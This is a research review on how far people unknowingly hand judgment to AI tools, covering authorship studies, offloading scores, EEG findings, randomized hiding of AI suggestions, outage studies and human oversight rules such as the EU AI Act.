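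### Who do people think wrote the text?

People's claims about who wrote a text can also differ from what they believe. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which AI wrote personalized text. Participants did not consider themselves the text's owners or authors, but they also avoided publicly naming the AI as the author. They gave similar justifications when they thought a human ghostwriter had written the text. Putting one's name on an AI's work may therefore be a social convention rather than a mistake about who wrote it.

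The more influence participants had over the text, the more they felt that they owned it. That seems reasonable, but it means people might feel that a suggested reply is their own after making a few edits.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study by Wasi and colleagues in which people claimed authorship of content they did not feel was their own. They also felt less ownership of AI-written poems than of technical content such as emails. If this difference holds generally, people may be especially ready to treat AI-written emails as their own, and much ambient AI appears in email.

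Neither measure shows how much someone contributed. *Authorship Drift* (2026) reports that earlier studies have found differences between people's claims of authorship and their objective contribution, but that few have examined both together.

Memory tests avoid part of this problem because they have a right answer. In the study by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually said a week later that the idea was theirs. They had pasted those ideas in from the chatbot themselves, because the software didn't let them type in ideas of their own. They rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 and were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence was no evidence that an idea was theirs.

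The researchers estimated that people who couldn't remember the source of an idea guessed that it was their own 57% of the time, while those who couldn't remember who had written a sentence guessed that it was the AI 60% of the time. Many said they had looked for clues in the writing style, such as tone or British spelling. An idea expressed in one's own words offers no such clues. People also claim each other's ideas after brainstorming in groups, so AI is not the only cause of this mistake.

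These errors also seem more likely to be sincere than those in a swap experiment, because participants had no mistake to point out to an experimenter and no obvious reason to falsely claim an idea about plastic waste.

### Does missing a swap mean that nobody judged?

Suppose a manager hires one of two good candidates. A week later, researchers show the manager a form naming the other candidate, and the manager explains why that person was the better choice. The manager may never have compared the two, but several other explanations are possible.

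| What may have happened | How researchers could check |
| --- | --- |
| The manager never compared the candidates | Randomly vary which candidate the AI recommends, and see whether managers' choices follow |
| The manager compared them and found them about equal | Ask how confident the manager is before making the swap |
| The manager chose carefully but forgot | Ask other managers a week later whom they chose, without any swap |
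| The manager noticed but said nothing | Ask privately afterwards, and pay for accurate answers |
| The manager noticed and changed their mind | Ask which candidate they chose at first and which they prefer now |

Only the first explanation means that the manager made no judgment. Wu's results show that the others can't be ignored. In more than a third of the swaps, people didn't object, yet the reasons they gave matched the response they had originally chosen. They had read that response closely enough to say what was good about it.

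People probably miss many swaps because they found the two options nearly equal. In both Tübingen experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been more confident in their choice. With faces, they also reported fewer swaps when the two were similarly attractive. In another study that Grassi and colleagues cite, children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps. A manager who can't decide between two candidates may still have judged them very well.

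Catching a swap doesn't prove that someone used judgment. A manager who always hires the first person on the AI's list could remember the name and object when it changes, without having read either application.

A missed swap can show that people's reports about their own choices are unreliable. In about a fifth of Wu's swaps, people gave specific reasons for a response they had rejected moments earlier. A manager's good explanation of a hiring decision is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons led to it. But a missed swap doesn't show how much the manager's own judgment contributed to the decision.

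Randomly varying the AI's recommendation, as in the experiments proposed earlier, could reveal an awareness gap without researchers having to swap anything, even if each manager makes only one decision. Suppose the AI recommends the first candidate to 100 managers and the second to another 100, and 90 in each group follow it. Then 90% of one group and 10% of the other would choose the first candidate, so the recommendation decided the choice for at least 80% of managers, and their own judgment decided it for at most 20%. If managers said on average that 70% of the decision was their own, the awareness gap would be at least 50 percentage points.

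Adding a swap could then test whether failing to notice one is a sign that managers did not use their own judgment. If it is, managers who followed the AI should overlook more swaps than those who overruled it. Some difference would be likely anyway, because people probably remember a decision better when they had to disagree with something to make it.

With ambient AI, there may be no original choice to replace. The Gmail user might defend a reply that said "bring pie" if researchers showed it to them later, even if they had never picked a dessert, or had picked cake and forgotten by the evening.

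## What can activity logs and brain recordings reveal?

A recording of the Gmail user's screen would show whether they typed "cake" or clicked on a suggestion, even if they had forgotten by the evening. Researchers can use such recordings to estimate how much of a task someone handed over, without planting errors or swapping choices. Researchers have also recorded brain activity while people worked with AI, but neither kind of record shows what the person believed.

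### Counting the steps that AI saved

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate what share of a task's steps a person avoided by using AI. They do it in four stages:

1. Software records the person's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots.
2. An AI model turns the recording into a list of n steps, such as editing a page or testing a button, and marks those that involved AI.
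3. For each marked step, a model writes out what an average person would have done without AI.
4. The researchers put these imagined steps in place of the marked ones and count the new total, m.

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a developer builds a web page in six steps, four alone and two with AI. Without AI, an average person would have needed three steps in place of each of the two AI steps, so the whole task would have taken 4 + 6 = 10 steps. The score is (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4, which means AI saved 40% of the steps.

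All steps count equally, although some take much more judgment than others. A developer who makes every important decision and leaves the typing to AI could score higher than one who types everything but lets AI decide how the program should work.

Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether time pressure raised the score. They had 40 freelance developers build simple web apps with any AI tools they liked. Developers given one hour averaged 0.451 and those given four hours averaged 0.308, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of their code that came from AI or in their own ratings of mental demand.

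A much simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI, also differed significantly between the groups. It was 16.4% in the one-hour sessions and 9.7% in the four-hour sessions. The imagined steps may therefore add little when the aim is only to compare groups. Both groups took about the same number of steps with AI (17 and 18 on average), but the developers with more time took more steps alone (157 compared with 132). Their lower scores may partly reflect extra work of their own, such as more testing, rather than less use of AI.

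### An average person, imagined by a model

The score depends heavily on a model's guess about work that never happened. Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of the developers to judge five guesses each about their own sessions. The developers rated more than 60% as reasonable and 15% as unreasonable. The scores also barely changed when the researchers used a different model or reworded some of the steps, but that consistency doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

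One of the paper's examples suggests how the score could be too high. A developer asked AI how to add a list of recipes to an app and read its plan. The model replaced this step with reading the documentation, writing the code and testing the app. If the developer then wrote and tested the code by hand, that work would count twice, once as something the developer did and once as something AI saved.

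Comparing everyone with the same average person also ignores differences in skill. An expert who accepts a block of AI code might have written it in a minute, while a beginner might never have managed it. The model would generate the same missing steps for both, so the score would overstate how much the expert offloaded and understate it for the beginner. Padmakumar and colleagues chose an average person because a short recording gives too little information about what a particular developer can do. They suggest tailoring the comparison to individuals as models of users improve.

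The method also misses thinking that doesn't show on the screen. A developer who looks at an AI's plan for two minutes may be checking every line or thinking about something unrelated.

### Did the developers know how much they had offloaded?

After finishing, the developers rated on a five-point scale how the thinking had been split between them and the AI. Those with higher offloading scores tended to credit the AI with more of the thinking, but the correlation among the 40 developers was only 0.23 (95% interval about −0.09 to 0.51), so the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in their ratings.

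A low correlation can arise even if developers know how much they offload. The score counts steps and the question was about thinking, so a developer who let AI do the typing could correctly report having done most of the thinking. The coarse scale and any errors in the imagined steps would also weaken the correlation. An expert who knows exactly what AI saved them will also seem wrong if the score compares them with an average person.

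A correlation can't show the size of the awareness gap, because it could be perfect even if every developer overstated their own share by 30 percentage points. The offloading score measures steps saved, not how much a person's judgment shaped the result.

Other answers suggest that the developers had some awareness. Those with higher scores felt less strongly that the finished project was their own (a correlation of −0.37).

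The interviews give better evidence that some offloading went unnoticed. The researchers quizzed everyone on how their own app worked, then interviewed two developers who had offloaded a lot and done badly. Some of the wrong answers concerned features that the developers hadn't known were in their apps, so they can't have used judgment on them. In other cases, they had asked the AI for a "typical" version of a feature and never checked what they got. Two people are far too few to tell how common this is.

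Across all 40 developers, the score correlated only weakly with quiz results (−0.145). Padmakumar and colleagues report a stronger correlation (−0.44) after excluding the 30% who had fairly high scores and still knew their code well. Excluding people who don't fit a pattern almost always makes it look stronger. Several of the excluded developers had used AI for things they didn't know how to do, and one described planning back and forth with it. They may have offloaded many steps and learned from the result.

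### Who set the goals in the conversation?

Chatbot conversations are easier to collect than screen recordings. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, an October 2026 paper, cites a study of such conversations as evidence that users overestimate their own contributions, but the conversations contain no such evidence.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. An AI model broke each conversation into goals, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, and specific requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. It then traced who had proposed each requirement and what had prompted it. Depending on the type of task, the chatbots made 11–26% of the contributions to shaping the goals and did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out.

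Users did about 80% of the goal-shaping in these conversations, but nobody asked them how much they thought they had contributed.

The 11–26% figure also combines large and small decisions. The chatbots rarely set the overall aim but often filled in the details. They contributed 33% of the specific requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Someone who asks for a day in Manhattan has chosen the destination, but the AI may have chosen the neighborhoods, the pace and the lunch spot. Whether they planned their own trip depends on which of those decisions matter to them.

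The method can trace only what appears in the conversation. In another set of conversations, AI agents, which act on their own as well as chat, contributed just 5–18% of the requirements. In simulations, making agents send a message before each action raised their share from 24.5% to 42.9%. Agents may propose more when they have to explain their actions, or they may make just as many choices without a message, in which case the analysis detects fewer of them. If the second explanation is right, the method would underestimate the influence of ambient AI, which seldom explains why it drafted one reply and not another.

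Kim and colleagues did ask about beliefs in a separate study of ten people. Each person planned a trip with a chatbot, then rated their own contribution and the AI's from 1 to 5. They then looked at an analysis of the conversation and rated both contributions again.

| Rating | Average change after seeing the analysis |
| --- | --- |
| Own share of carrying out the work | −1.8 |
| AI's share of carrying out the work | +0.5 |
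| Own share of shaping the goals | +0.2 |
| AI's share of shaping the goals | −0.4 |

If the analysis was right, people had taken too much credit for carrying out the work and slightly too little for deciding what it should be. Nine of the ten said they noticed something new. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may have moved their ratings toward the numbers on the screen. Researchers could test this by showing some people false numbers. If their ratings moved as far, the original shift would be poor evidence that anyone had learned something about their own work. Some people may also have counted writing instructions as carrying out the work at first, then reinterpreted the question when they saw how the analysis used the term.

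Researchers can also compare logs from before and after AI became available, without using a model to estimate the work that users skipped. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's own offloading, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This is good evidence that many students had stopped doing the work. They presumably knew they were skipping work when they pasted a problem into ChatGPT, but they may not have known how much less they would remember.

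### What brain recordings add

The best-known brain study of people using AI is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, while people wrote essays. They divided 54 people into three equal groups that used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 people from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups switched to the other group's way of writing.

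The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different sensors are linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. When they later wrote without ChatGPT, their results did not fully recover. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt".

The study attracted a lot of publicity, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists were warning against reading too much into it. The researchers' *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* asks people not to say that AI makes users "dumb" or causes "brain rot".

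Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the study needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80% chance would take roughly 100. The evidence for lasting effects is weaker still, because it comes from the fourth session, which had only 18 people in two groups. Those people were also writing on topics they had written about before, so practice may have affected the results.

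The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of sensors and did not fully explain how they corrected for running so many. At the usual threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests would come out significant by chance alone. The report of the fourth session also contradicts itself about whether people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more or less accurately than those who switched the other way.

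Some of the results also don't fit the headline finding. In one range of brain-wave frequencies, Stanković and colleagues count a larger number of significant connections for the ChatGPT group than for the group without tools. The search engine group was as good at quoting its essays as the group without tools, so using an outside source did not seem to harm memory by itself.

#### Less activity may mean efficiency

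Even a large, careful study that found less brain activity with AI would be hard to interpret. People often show less activity on a task after practicing it, because they need less effort to do it well. A writer who leaves spelling and sentence structure to ChatGPT may likewise have less to do overall but still think hard about whether the argument is sound. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity could reflect a different strategy, shifts in attention or lower motivation.

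Physical measures also give conflicting results. In the study of software developers who reacted to small vibrations, mental load seemed to rise when they used AI.

Researchers could plant errors to help tell whether low brain activity reflects efficiency or inattention. Suppose they recorded participants' brain activity while the participants decided whether to approve paragraphs from ChatGPT, some of which contradicted the source material. If participants showed less activity than when writing alone but still caught the contradictions, they would be working efficiently. If those with the least activity missed the most contradictions, low activity would be a better sign that someone had stopped checking.

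If anything, the study suggests that the ChatGPT users noticed their offloading. Stanković and colleagues note that these users may have felt less ownership because they had written less, in which case they knew roughly how little they had contributed. But Kosmyna and colleagues did not compare each person's sense of authorship with a measure of their contribution, so we don't know how accurate that sense was. An EEG recording could not settle this, because a person who believes they are thinking hard and one who knows they are making little effort might produce the same signal.

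### Does showing people their offloading change it?

Two recent experiments tried to change how people use AI by supporting metacognition, which means noticing and managing one's own thinking. Only one showed participants how much they had handed over to the AI.

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested 704 British adults in August 2026. They practiced ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Most had a chatbot during practice, which gave hints by default and the full answer only on request. Some got feedback after every problem that described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding next time. A bar chart showed where the work fell between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". Others earned points, up to 10 for a correct answer if they had used nothing beyond hints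 but only 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | Problems on which people requested the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would request a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Points had no significant effect on either. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and used one-sided tests. Both effects of feedback were significant in those tests but would narrowly miss significance in two-sided tests, so the evidence for feedback is promising but not strong.

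About the same share of people requested at least one full answer with feedback (38%) as without it (39%). But after requesting one, people without feedback requested another on the next problem 69.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% for people with feedback. People who got feedback seem to have requested a full answer, read what that meant for their practice, and then done it less often. Points mainly led people to use the chatbot less for any purpose.

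It is unclear whether people learned anything new from the feedback. They had to ask the chatbot for each full answer, so they almost certainly knew where it came from. They also predicted their test scores and rated their confidence in each answer, but neither kind of self-judgment improved significantly. The feedback may have reminded people that practice matters, or they may have behaved better because the software was commenting on them.

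The result still contrasts with the failed warnings about biased autocomplete, perhaps because this feedback described what each person had just done and gave them something easy to change. It is easier for people to request fewer answers than for writers to undo an argument's influence on their opinions.

#### Making people plan first

In the October 2026 experiment, 297 American workers wrote two professional briefs with AI, such as a proposal on a four-day week for city employees. About half used a scaffold for the first brief, an extra set of controls where they specified the reader, the purpose and the parts of the task before the AI wrote a draft. Everyone wrote the second brief with an ordinary chatbot.

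People who used the scaffold wrote slightly better briefs, both while they had it (an effect size of 0.29) and after it was removed (0.21). An AI judge scored the briefs. Human raters, who read about a fifth of them, found larger benefits. Three days later, 64.6% of the scaffold group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 45.6% of the others. But only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

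Three days later, more than half of the people who had used an ordinary chatbot and answered the question couldn't say what they had written about. Many of them may have put little effort into the work, but forgetting doesn't show that they used no judgment, since people also forget things they thought about carefully. On the second brief, 40% of all participants pasted a large part of the assignment into the chatbot, even though the best briefs earned a bonus. This pasting is easy to see in a log, and the people who did it presumably knew they were doing it.

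The scaffold made people do more of the planning but never showed them what they had offloaded, so the experiment didn't test whether showing them would help. People who used the scaffold rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding than the other participants did. They also felt less in control, even though the software had them make more of the decisions. A sense of control may therefore be a poor guide to how much a person is deciding. Users can feel more in control with an ordinary chatbot that returns a finished brief without having them make decisions along the way.

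## How could hidden offloading be measured in everyday use?

Most of the methods so far need a record of the user asking for help, which ambient AI doesn't leave. When someone types a request to a chatbot, researchers can compare the chatbot's answer with the finished work. The Gmail user didn't request anything, and if they read the suggested reply and then type "cake would be lovely" themselves instead of clicking on it, a log would record an email written without AI.

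Logs of search queries and clicks are not enough to follow what people do, because people can read an AI summary on the results page and act on it without clicking (*SearchLog*, 2026). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 Americans and found that they clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only about 1% of visits. In the other visits, some people may have relied on the summary completely, and others may never have looked at it.

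People usually see the AI's suggestion before they choose, so there is also no unaided choice to compare with. Asking them to answer first changes how they think, and people who know that someone is checking how they use suggestions will probably read them more carefully.

### Hiding suggestions at random

Researchers could get around most of these problems by randomly hiding some of the suggestions:

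1. The software generates a suggestion for every decision and records it.
2. It shows about half of the suggestions, chosen at random, and hides the rest without leaving a blank space.
3. Researchers compare how often people choose the AI's option when they see it and when they don't.
4. They ask people how often a suggestion changed their choice.
5. They subtract the reported influence from the measured influence.

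influence = share choosing the AI's option when shown − share choosing it when hidden

awareness gap = measured influence − reported influence

Suppose an office manager arranges 200 meetings. Calendar software selects a time for each but shows its choice for only half of them. The manager picks the software's time for 70 of the 100 meetings where it is shown and 45 of the 100 where it is hidden. Showing the suggestions therefore raised the share by 25 percentage points, so the 70% agreement rate alone would overstate the manager's reliance on them.

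If the manager says that suggestions changed 5 choices in 100, the awareness gap is about 20 points, because the manager believes their own judgment decided 95% of the choices and the measured figure is about 75%.

With 200 decisions, the estimate of influence is still rough:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.13, or 13 points

The true influence probably lies between 12 and 38 points, and the gap between 7 and 33. The manager almost certainly underestimates the software's influence, but the size of the underestimate is very uncertain. Halving the margin of error would take 800 meetings. Measuring a group is much easier. With 100 managers and 20 meetings each, the margin would fall to about 4 points, or a little more if some managers are much easier to influence than others.

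### Why 25 points is a minimum

Some changes cancel out. Seeing the AI's time might lead the manager to adopt it in 30 cases and reject it in 5 where they would otherwise have chosen it. The total would still be 45 + 30 − 5 = 70, but the suggestions would have changed 35 choices and the gap would be 30 points. Apart from sampling error, the simple subtraction can understate how many choices changed but can't overstate it.

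Habit could hide more of the software's influence. If the software has proposed Tuesday mornings for months, the manager may pick Tuesday mornings even when it suggests nothing. Researchers would then mistake a preference learned from the software for the manager's own. Starting the study when the software is introduced, before the habit forms, would help.

### Good advice and poor advice

The manager may also have thought about every suggestion. Perhaps they had a time in mind, saw that the AI's was better for everyone and took it. They would still be wrong about how often they took the AI's time, but they would have judged each suggestion themselves.

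To find out, researchers could include some suggestions that are poor but harmless, such as a time that clashes with nothing but leaves everyone with an awkward half-hour gap. Two managers who respond identically to good suggestions could respond very differently to poor ones, as in these invented figures:

| Suggestions | AI's option chosen when hidden | AI's option chosen when shown | Influence |
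| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good ones, either manager | 45 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 25 points |
| Poor ones, manager who checks | 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 2 points |
| Poor ones, manager who doesn't | 10 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 23 points |

Like the discrimination score, this method compares responses to good and bad advice, but it also subtracts the choices people would have made anyway. It works without a right answer, as long as colleagues agree beforehand that some options are worse.

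The poor suggestions have to be rare, or people will learn to distrust the software. If one suggestion in 20 is poor, a manager would have to see 2,000 suggestions to see 100 poor ones, so this part of the design is realistic only for groups.

### What each method measures

The combined design fills a gap left by the other methods, which mostly measure only one of exercise, ability and belief.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
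| --- | --- | --- |
| Test without AI | Ability | Whether people use the skill when the AI is on |
| Planted errors | Exercise | Tasks with no right answer |
| Survey or self-estimate | Belief | Offloading that people haven't noticed |
| Secretly swapped choice | Whether people report a swap, a rough sign of belief | How they made the original choice |
| Activity log | Steps that AI saved, a rough sign of exercise | Thinking that leaves no trace |
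| Hiding suggestions at random | Exercise, if some suggestions are poor | Belief, and changes that cancel out |
| Hiding suggestions and asking about influence | Exercise and belief | Ability, unless the choices have right answers |

### An experiment that hid Google's summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, carried out the first half of this design. They recruited 1,065 Americans to use a Chrome extension for up to two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 got Google's conversational AI Mode, and many dropped out or found ways around it.

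The extension detected when Google would have shown a summary, which was on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 links to other websites when they saw the summary and 0.61 when the extension hid it. When Google would not have shown a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the summaries probably caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page.

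More than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to the search page or weren't sure, and those who were unsure didn't guess what had changed. So researchers can hide ambient AI for two weeks without alerting its users, at least when it normally appears on fewer than half of pages.

This doesn't show that people were unaware of the summaries' influence. Someone may know that they often read the summary instead of opening a website and still not notice that summaries are missing for two weeks. The study also measured clicks rather than the conclusions people reached. Its preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling and time spent as the main outcomes, along with a survey about the search experience and the value of AI summaries. Researchers could have learned more by asking people who saw summaries how many links they would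 have clicked without them, then comparing the answers with 0.61.

In a later write-up of the research, Agarwal and Sen report that summaries did not measurably improve people's ratings of the quality of their searches or the ease of finding information. People's satisfaction may therefore give them little warning when a summary changes what they read.

### Comparing influence with belief

*First Impressions* comes closer to the second half of the design. Participants ranked AI summaries as more influential than customer reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although the summaries had more influence on their opinions in about 27% to 28%. They gave the reviews too much credit in about 28% of cases, and the AI too much in 5%.

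A ranking can't show the size of the gap, though. Participants ranked the sources by importance, and someone might consider the reviews more important while knowing that the summary had changed their mind. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) treats people's view of the AI, whether they recognized its influence, and the change in their decisions as separate outcomes. However, measuring that change requires asking people for a decision before they hear the advice, which the hiding design doesn't require.

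### When the AI goes down

Outages take AI away from people without a researcher choosing who loses it. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Singapore Management University puts the drop at roughly 10% of average trading volume. This is good evidence that some investors relied on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show which ones did or whether they knew it. Every investor might have traded a little less, or a few might have stopped completely.

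Outages can also show which part of a job depends on AI. *AIDA* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compares it with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer accounts than usual released new trading programs. Releases rebounded on the third day after the outage, so people had probably postponed some of the work. Programs already running traded as before, so the traders seem to have used AI to write their programs but not to run them.

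Losing AI for a few hours doesn't always slow people down. *AIDA* also cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the workers kept their faster pace, perhaps because they had learned from using it.

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) used ChatGPT outages to study learning among 113 students in two programming courses in 2023. An outage affected whichever students were doing their homework at the time, so it was a bit like withholding ChatGPT at random. The researchers compared each student's code with 50 ChatGPT solutions to the same question. Students working during an outage submitted code that looked less like ChatGPT's.

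Lehmann and colleagues used only the differences caused by ChatGPT outages to estimate that submitting a copy of ChatGPT's solution lowered a student's grades on later questions by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. Similar code is an imperfect sign of copying, because two people who solve an easy exercise alone may write nearly the same code. The method also can't detect students who asked ChatGPT for an explanation and then wrote their own code. In two laboratory experiments by the same researchers, access to ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on learning.

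People usually know about an outage, unlike a hidden suggestion, so they can wait, switch to another provider or try harder. Outages are therefore better evidence that people depend on AI than of how they behave on a normal day.

### Asking people as they go

In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users in South Korea gave up AI chatbots and similar tools for four working days. They wrote at least five short entries a day, whenever they felt the urge to use AI, and gave interviews afterwards. Some realized that they had been delegating tasks at the core of their profession, including one who called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

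The diarists often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI, and Oh and colleagues conclude that these users hadn't been fully aware of how much it sped them up. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that people expect AI to save more time than it does. But nobody timed the diarists, and they were heavy users working without familiar tools. Someone who hasn't searched the web by hand for a year may be slow at it.

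Repeated short surveys could also measure what people believe about a suggestion before they forget it. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, collected repeated reports during daily life on the grounds that they are more accurate than later interviews. Cobb and Gross compared three ways of timing such questions with 17 participants: prompts at set times, prompts after particular events, and questions about the previous day. Questions about the previous day should disturb people least. Asking the office manager right after a meeting request whether the suggestion changed their choice would capture the answer while the memory is fresh, but it would also reveal what the study was about.

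Asking about only a few decisions would be less obvious but also less precise. If the manager answered the question 20 times and said "yes" once, the best estimate would be 5%, but anything from almost zero to about 25% would be plausible. A sensible compromise is to ask rarely during the study and get an overall estimate at the end. Researchers could question some people only at the end, to see whether the earlier questions had made the others more careful.

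### Amplification and delegation

Even a person with no awareness gap may be losing skill. Di Santi and Florida's framework is more useful here. It uses three scores on the same kind of task: the person's, the AI's and their joint score. It distinguishes amplification, in which the person and the AI do better together than either does alone and the person keeps their unaided skill, from delegation, in which the person hands over more and more of the reasoning.

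amplification index = (joint score − better of the two separate scores) / better of the two separate scores

dependency ratio = AI's score / joint score

drift rate = change in the person's unaided score / time between tests

In their example, an engineer working alone finds the cause of 70% of faults, the AI alone finds 80%, and together they find 92%. The amplification index is (92 − 80)/80, or 0.15, so the two work well together. The dependency ratio is 80/92, or 0.87, which their rule of thumb classes as dominated by AI. If the engineer's unaided score fell from 70% in January to 64% in July, the drift rate would be −1 point a month, and the joint score might not show the decline.

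Di Santi and Florida's simulations show that the framework's dependency ratio doesn't really measure dependence, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it on real people. In one set of simulations, the workers who used AI least had a ratio of 1.48, while those who delegated everything had a ratio of 1.00. The first group's ratio was higher because they scored far below the AI. Di Santi and Florida warn that a ratio above 1 means the person and the AI work badly together, but an employer could easily mistake it for heavy dependence.

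The drift rate can also miss a loss that has already happened. In that set, it was close to zero for every group, including the workers who delegated everything and had very little skill left. The figures came from the end of the simulation, when those workers probably had little more to lose. This is another reason to test people before the AI is introduced.

The simulations can't show how often real people benefit from AI. In 2,640 versions of the original model, the joint score never beat the better of the separate scores, because a worker who used AI simply got the AI's result. With an added term that let human skill improve that result, the joint score beat the better separate score in 46% of 1,215 runs.

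When choices have right answers, researchers could measure the framework's unaided and joint scores by randomly hiding suggestions. Choices made with the suggestion hidden would give the unaided score, and those made with it shown would give the joint score. People wouldn't know they were taking a test, so the unaided score would reflect their ordinary effort. The framework doesn't include what people believe, so researchers would still have to ask them.

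### Consent, privacy and access

Researchers could ask people in advance to consent to a general description of the experiment, for instance that the software may withhold or change some suggestions over the next three months. They can't reveal exactly which suggestions are poor without ruining the experiment, but telling people nothing would be deceptive. Afterwards, they should tell people what they changed and why, show them their own results and let them withdraw their data.

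The existing studies did some of this. Agarwal and Sen obtained ethics board approval and informed consent, and asked people at the end what they thought the study was about. Oh and colleagues also had ethics approval and told participants they could quit at any time, because working without AI might be stressful.

Showing people poor suggestions requires stricter rules than hiding suggestions, because a poor suggestion misleads them, while hiding one only returns them to the software as it was before the feature existed. Suggesting an awkward meeting time is acceptable if the software corrects it before the invitation goes out, but giving a poor suggestion about medication is not acceptable.

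Studying everyday use also means collecting a lot of private information. Agarwal and Sen's extension checked the previous 20 days of browsing history and required access to Chrome's incognito mode. Email would be even more sensitive, and it contains the words of people who never agreed to take part. The software could compare each choice with the suggestion on the user's device and send researchers only a record of whether it showed the suggestion and whether the choice matched.

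Employees may find it hard to refuse a study run by their employer, and a manager could misuse an employee's measured awareness gap in a performance review. Independent researchers could keep individual results private and give the employer only averages.

The companies that own the software can run these tests most easily. In October and November 2024, The Washington Post ran an experiment with 37,561 readers, randomly showing or withholding an AI answer above the search results on its site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes that experiment. Outside researchers rarely have such access. Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension, which worked only for people who used Chrome on a desktop computer.

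Access for outside researchers matters because companies have an interest in the results. Google has said that its summaries send websites higher-quality visits, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they clicked through to, or in how often they left right away. To run the full design on Gmail's suggested replies, independent researchers would need Google's help to reach people who read their email in the phone app.

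## What does this mean for human oversight of AI?

Laws and companies often rely on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. Unnoticed offloading makes this risky, because someone who has stopped checking may sincerely say that they check everything. The argument has four steps:

1. A person who oversees an AI prevents harm only if they would catch some of its errors.
2. Most rules check that someone is present, trained or has given approval. They don't check whether that person catches errors.
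3. The person's own assurance is weak evidence that they are checking.
4. Complying with the rules therefore doesn't show that the oversight works.

Oversight may still work. A hospital that follows every rule may have excellent radiologists, but its records would look much the same if the radiologists approved whatever the AI marked.

### Green's critique

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green found no policy that required anyone to test how well people work with an algorithm before an agency adopts it.

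According to Green, people generally can't do the overseeing that these policies require, and the promise of oversight makes governments too comfortable with bad algorithms. It also shifts blame onto the people who use the algorithms. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the leaders and companies behind such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who use it.

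### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) covers "high-risk" AI, including many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system automatically or too much ("automation bias").

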